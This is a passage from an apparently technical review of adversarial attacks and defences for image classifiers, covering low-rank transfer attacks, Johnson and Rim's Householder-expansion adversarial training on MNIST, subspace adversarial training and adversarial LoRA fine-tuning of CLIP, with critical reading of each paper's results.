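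The shuffle is the key comparison because it preserves the matrix rank of every perturbation and the dimension of the subspace but destroys the smoothness. If the shuffled waves did no better than random vectors, low rank alone would give no advantage. If the trained decoder did better than both the smooth waves and the untrained decoder, that would show that the reference gradients contributed something beyond smoothness. It would also help to compute the target's true gradients, which a researcher can do even if an attacker can't, and report the share of their energy in each linear subspace.

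### Low rank inside the network

*Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents LRS-Attack, which applies low-rank structure to the model's internal features instead of the search directions. The attack computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on the perturbation to fool other models too, so it doesn't estimate gradients from queries.

LRS-Attack splits the surrogate's hidden features into a low-rank part, meant to capture the dominant content of the image, and a sparse part for local details. It uses the sparse part in early layers, both parts in middle layers and the low-rank part in deep layers, and combines the resulting outputs to guide the attack. Pu and colleagues argue that attacking the full features exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share, and they report better transfer than earlier methods on ImageNet,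 for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

LRS-Attack does not limit the rank of the perturbation or the dimension of the space it comes from. A perturbation whose channels have full rank can cause a low-rank change in the features, because the network's layers discard much of their input. The attack's success is evidence that different models have similar dominant features, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that adversarial perturbations are themselves low-rank.

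## Adversarial training along few directions

If a model has only a few harmful directions at each image, a defence could train against those alone and skip the search for a perturbation. That search accounts for most of the cost of adversarial training, which minimises a loss with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

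For every batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum in $K$ steps. Each step uses a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the image, and the optimiser updates the weights only after the last step. The steps cannot run in parallel because each starts where the previous one ended. Johnson and Rim (2026) timed this on a small MNIST network in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. One epoch took about $5.4 + 2.65K$ seconds, so the usual 40 steps made training about 20 times slower.

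Confining PGD to a few directions does not reduce this cost, as the running times of LoRa-PGD showed. To save time, the defender must know the directions without searching for them. Johnson and Rim propose reading them from the network's ordinary forward pass.

### ReLU as a rank-one change

Their method applies to networks that alternate $L$ affine maps (a weight matrix plus a bias) with $L-1$ layers of ReLU units. Let $z$ be the vector that enters one ReLU layer, and let $n$ contain its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU returns $z - n$. If $v = n/\|n\|_2$, then $v^\top z = \|n\|_2$, because $z$ and $n$ agree wherever $n$ is nonzero. Therefore

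$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z - n = z - v(v^\top z) = (I - vv^\top)z.$$

For example, the negative part of $z = (2,-3,1,-4)$ is $n = (0,-3,0,-4)$, which has length 5, so $v = n/5 = (0,-0.6,0,-0.8)$. Subtracting $5v$ from $z$ removes the negative part and leaves $(2,0,1,0)$.

Johnson and Rim reach the same formula by writing ReLU as the average of $z$ and $|z|$. These two vectors have equal length, so a Householder reflection, $I - 2vv^\top$, turns one into the other. This is why they call the result the low-rank Householder expansion.

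With three affine maps and no biases, the network becomes

$$f(x) = W_3(I - v_2v_2^\top)W_2(I - v_1v_1^\top)W_1x.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The term $W_3W_2W_1$ is the same for every image. The other three each contain an outer product, so they have rank one. Two of them depend on the image only through $v_1^\top W_1x$, and the other only through $v_2^\top W_2W_1x$, so their sum has rank at most 2.

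In general, the expansion has $2^{L-1}$ terms and splits the network into a fixed affine map $F_0$ and an input-dependent part $F_\sigma$ of rank at most $L-1$. The input directions that affect $F_\sigma$ are

$$\psi_\ell = W_1^\top W_2^\top \cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The method finds these directions by taking the negative entries at each ReLU layer during the forward pass and multiplying them by the transposed weights of the earlier layers. This does not require the derivative of the loss, but the multiplications are the same as in a backward pass without the activations.

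### What the bound leaves out

The number of directions depends on the network's depth, while the row-space bound depends on the number of classes. The ImageNet network VGG-16 has 15 ReLU layers and five max-pooling layers, and each pooling layer can be rewritten as two ReLU layers. The depth bound is therefore 25, compared with 999 for cross-entropy gradients.

But the class-count bound applies to the whole Jacobian, while the depth bound applies only to $F_\sigma$. The sixteen-pixel classifier has no ReLU layers, so its $F_\sigma$ is zero and the expansion gives no directions. The classifier is still easy to fool because all of its sensitivity comes from $F_0$.

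The split also depends on how one writes the network, so two descriptions of the same network can have different fixed parts. Johnson and Rim give two exact ways to express the maximum of two non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$ with ReLU units. Removing the activations to obtain $F_0$ leaves $a + b$ in one version and $b$ in the other.

A more serious problem is that the rank-one formula with a fixed $v$ is exact at $z$ but not around it. Adding $(0, 0.4, 0, -0.3)$ to the example leaves the negative entries negative, so ReLU still returns $(2,0,1,0)$, but the matrix $I - vv^\top$ gives $(2,0.4,1,-0.3)$. To match ReLU near $z$ as well, the matrix would have to set both inactive units to zero, which is a rank-two change to the identity.

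The rank-one weight change that imitates a perturbation has the same limitation. Johnson and Rim say their expansion is accurate to first order near the image, but this is not true in general when a layer has two or more inactive units. The bound of $L-1$ therefore does not limit the number of harmful directions, and only experiments can show how many of them the $\psi_\ell$ capture.

### Removing seven directions

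All of Johnson and Rim's experiments use MNIST. Their network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classifies 99.48% of test images correctly. It has three ReLU layers, and its two pooling layers count as four more, so the expansion gives seven directions for each image, out of a possible 784. They limit a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length to a fraction of the image's length, which is about 9.2. When the limit was a tenth of the image's length, AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, succeeded on 28.01% of images.

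Johnson and Rim then removed each perturbation's component in the seven-dimensional subspace, and the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 25.42%, so the perturbations' success depends partly on those seven directions.

Their conclusion that adversarial perturbations lie in this subspace is too strong. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary fails if it is shortened slightly. On the same network, AutoAttack's success rate was 4.0% at a budget of 0.05 and 11.08% at 0.075, so it would have been about 9.2% near 0.07. Removing the seven directions thus weakened the attack about as much as shortening every perturbation by 30%. In a linear model, this would mean that the subspace holds about 30% of a typical perturbation's energy. That is far more than the 0.9% expected of a random subspace, but most of the energy lies outside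 the seven directions.

The remaining 9.20% also understates what an attacker could do without the seven directions. AutoAttack searched the whole input space, and the projection then shortened its perturbations. An attack that searched only outside the subspace could use the full budget and would probably succeed more often. Making the network completely insensitive to the seven directions would still leave it open to such an attack.

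A useful control would remove the perturbation's component in the row space of the Jacobian, which has at most ten dimensions here. As long as the scores stay linear, this would cancel the perturbation's entire effect. The comparison would show how much the expansion misses relative to a subspace of similar size found by differentiation.

Johnson and Rim also attacked images along each of the seven directions, trying both signs and lengths up to three times the budget of 0.1. This succeeded on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. At a length equal to the budget, the attack succeeded on only 0.64%. Combinations of the seven might do better, but each one alone is a poor substitute for an optimised perturbation.

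### Training without an input search

Even with seven known directions, training on each of them in both signs would take 14 forward passes per image, which is roughly the work of seven PGD steps. Johnson and Rim use a cheaper penalty on the class scores. For each ReLU layer, they send the difference between its output and its input through the later layers with the activations left out. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a vector of changes to the class scores. The training loss is

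$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} L\big(f(x) + \gamma\phi_\ell,\; p(x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ contains the probabilities that the network currently predicts and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is small if adding a multiple of $\phi_\ell$ hardly changes the prediction. The method never perturbs an image, so it trains against the effects of the seven directions on the output and not along the directions themselves.

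An epoch took 12.7 seconds, the equivalent of training with 2.8 PGD steps. With 40 PGD steps, an epoch took 8.7 times as long. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. Both PGD models were trained at a relative budget of 0.075.

| Relative $\ell_2$ budget | Undefended | Johnson and Rim | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
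| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The new method matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.020. Johnson and Rim regard this as their main result, but attacks with such small budgets do little damage. The undefended network is only 0.10 points behind their model at 0.012 and 0.34 points behind at 0.020. Johnson and Rim also chose their model from 25 random initialisations by its validation accuracy, and they say the small margins need checking with more random seeds.

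The results at larger budgets are better evidence that the penalty works. Between 0.05 and 0.15, the penalty achieves about four-fifths of 3-step training's improvement over the undefended network. But 3-step training takes almost the same amount of compute, so it is the better choice at these budgets. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, both PGD models were more accurate than the new model at every budget. At 0.15, the new model's accuracy was 12.57%, compared with 38.42% for 3-step training.

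Johnson and Rim attribute the gap to the expansion being local. It uses the activations at the clean image, but a larger perturbation switches many units on or off. PGD, by contrast, recomputes the gradient as it moves. They add that the directions do not depend on the label, so the directions show where the network is sensitive but not where the nearest decision boundary lies. The penalty also does not act directly on $F_0$, which can be a source of vulnerability at any budget.

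The robustness seems genuine. When a defence only makes gradients useless to the attacker, perturbations computed on another model often work better than a direct attack. Here the direct attack worked better. At a budget of 0.075, accuracy was 94.94% under the direct attack, 97.28% under perturbations from a second model trained the same way, and 98.47% under perturbations from the undefended network.

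### Few directions in the weights

A defence can also restrict how the weights change instead of restricting the perturbation. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did this to prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, the form of adversarial training that needs the least compute. In catastrophic overfitting, the model suddenly learns to resist the single-step attack but loses all resistance to PGD, often within one epoch. Li and colleagues noticed that the weight gradients of individual images grow sharply when this happens, and they reasoned that confining training to a subspace might prevent the overfitting.

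Sub-AT begins with ordinary adversarial training and saves the weights about twice per epoch, stopping before overfitting starts. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, single-step training on CIFAR-10 gives 131 saved versions from 65 epochs. Sub-AT subtracts the average of these versions and uses a singular value decomposition to find the 80 directions in which the weights moved most. It then returns to the initial weights and trains again, projecting every weight gradient onto those directions.

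The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. "Best" refers to the saved model with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, and "final" to the average over the last five epochs. The times for Sub-AT include the initial run.

| Training | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 39.95% | 0.00% | 37.55% | 1.6 |
| Single-step, Sub-AT | 48.22% | 47.88% | 44.20% | 1.0 |
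| Single-step, Sub-AT, trained at 16/255 | 51.46% | 51.22% | 46.11% | 1.0 |
| 10-step PGD | 50.79% | 42.51% | 47.29% | 7.0 |
| 10-step PGD, Sub-AT | 52.48% | 52.01% | 48.37% | 4.9 |

Sub-AT prevented the collapse and nearly removed the slower decline seen in 10-step training. With a larger training budget, single-step Sub-AT came close to 10-step training in a seventh of the time, although the best 10-step model still scored slightly higher under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the best single-step Sub-AT model reached 18.79% accuracy under PGD, versus 19.84% for 10-step training.

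Changing the subspace dimension between 50 and 100 altered the best robust accuracy by less than one point. A few dozen well-chosen weight directions are evidently enough for robust training on these datasets. The directions came from a run that was already learning robust features, so the result does not show that 80 random directions would work. The result is also consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that training stalls in the sharp directions where gradients concentrate, because Sub-AT selects directions by how far the weights moved, not by gradient size.

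Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, limit matrix rank instead. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, fine-tunes CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. It applies LoRA at rank 2 to the image and text encoders and solves

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(W_0 + BA,\, \delta),$$

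where $\Delta$ is an $\ell_\infty$ budget with no limit on the rank of $\delta$. The algorithm alternates between $\tau$ gradient steps on the perturbation and one step on the LoRA factors.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for two sizes of training set.

| Training images per class | Method | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LoRA | 70.24% | 15.14% | 4.73% |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, $\tau = 10$ | 42.88% | 30.12% | 22.38% |
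| 16 | LoRA | 73.41% | 14.56% | 5.51% |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, $\tau = 1$ | 72.03% | 44.41% | 30.24% |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, $\tau = 10$ | 67.00% | 54.71% | 57.56% |

With 16 images per class, average PGD accuracy over eight datasets rose by at least 29 points, and average clean accuracy fell by at most 2.24 points. With one image per class, clean accuracy dropped sharply. The PGD figures come from a test budget only a fifth as large as the training budget, so they provide little evidence about robustness to strong attacks at the full budget. The main comparison is with LoRA without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the rank limit reduces robustness.

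Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges, but they assume the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. Cross-entropy is convex in the perturbation within each linear region of a ReLU classifier, so the proof would not cover such a network.

### Restricting weights and perturbations together

None of these methods confines both the weight update and the perturbation to few dimensions. AdvCLIP-LoRA comes closest, perhaps unintentionally. As written, its algorithm adds the same perturbation to every image in a batch and carries it over to the next batch. The model therefore trains against one direction at a time, as it would with a universal perturbation. But that direction changes during training, and each channel of the perturbation, viewed as a matrix, can have any rank.

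Savostianova et al. and Liu et al. recommend low-rank perturbations for adversarial training, but neither group combines them with low-rank weight updates. Adding low-rank perturbations to LoRA would save little extra memory and no time.

An experiment could train four models, one for each combination of full or LoRA weight updates with unrestricted or low-rank perturbations, and then attack all four without a rank limit. This unrestricted test is essential because robustness to the perturbations used in training may not extend to others, as it did not for the classifier that Sitawarin and colleagues trained on transferred perturbations. If the models trained on low-rank perturbations resisted the attacks as well as the others did, a defender could train on low-rank perturbations alone.
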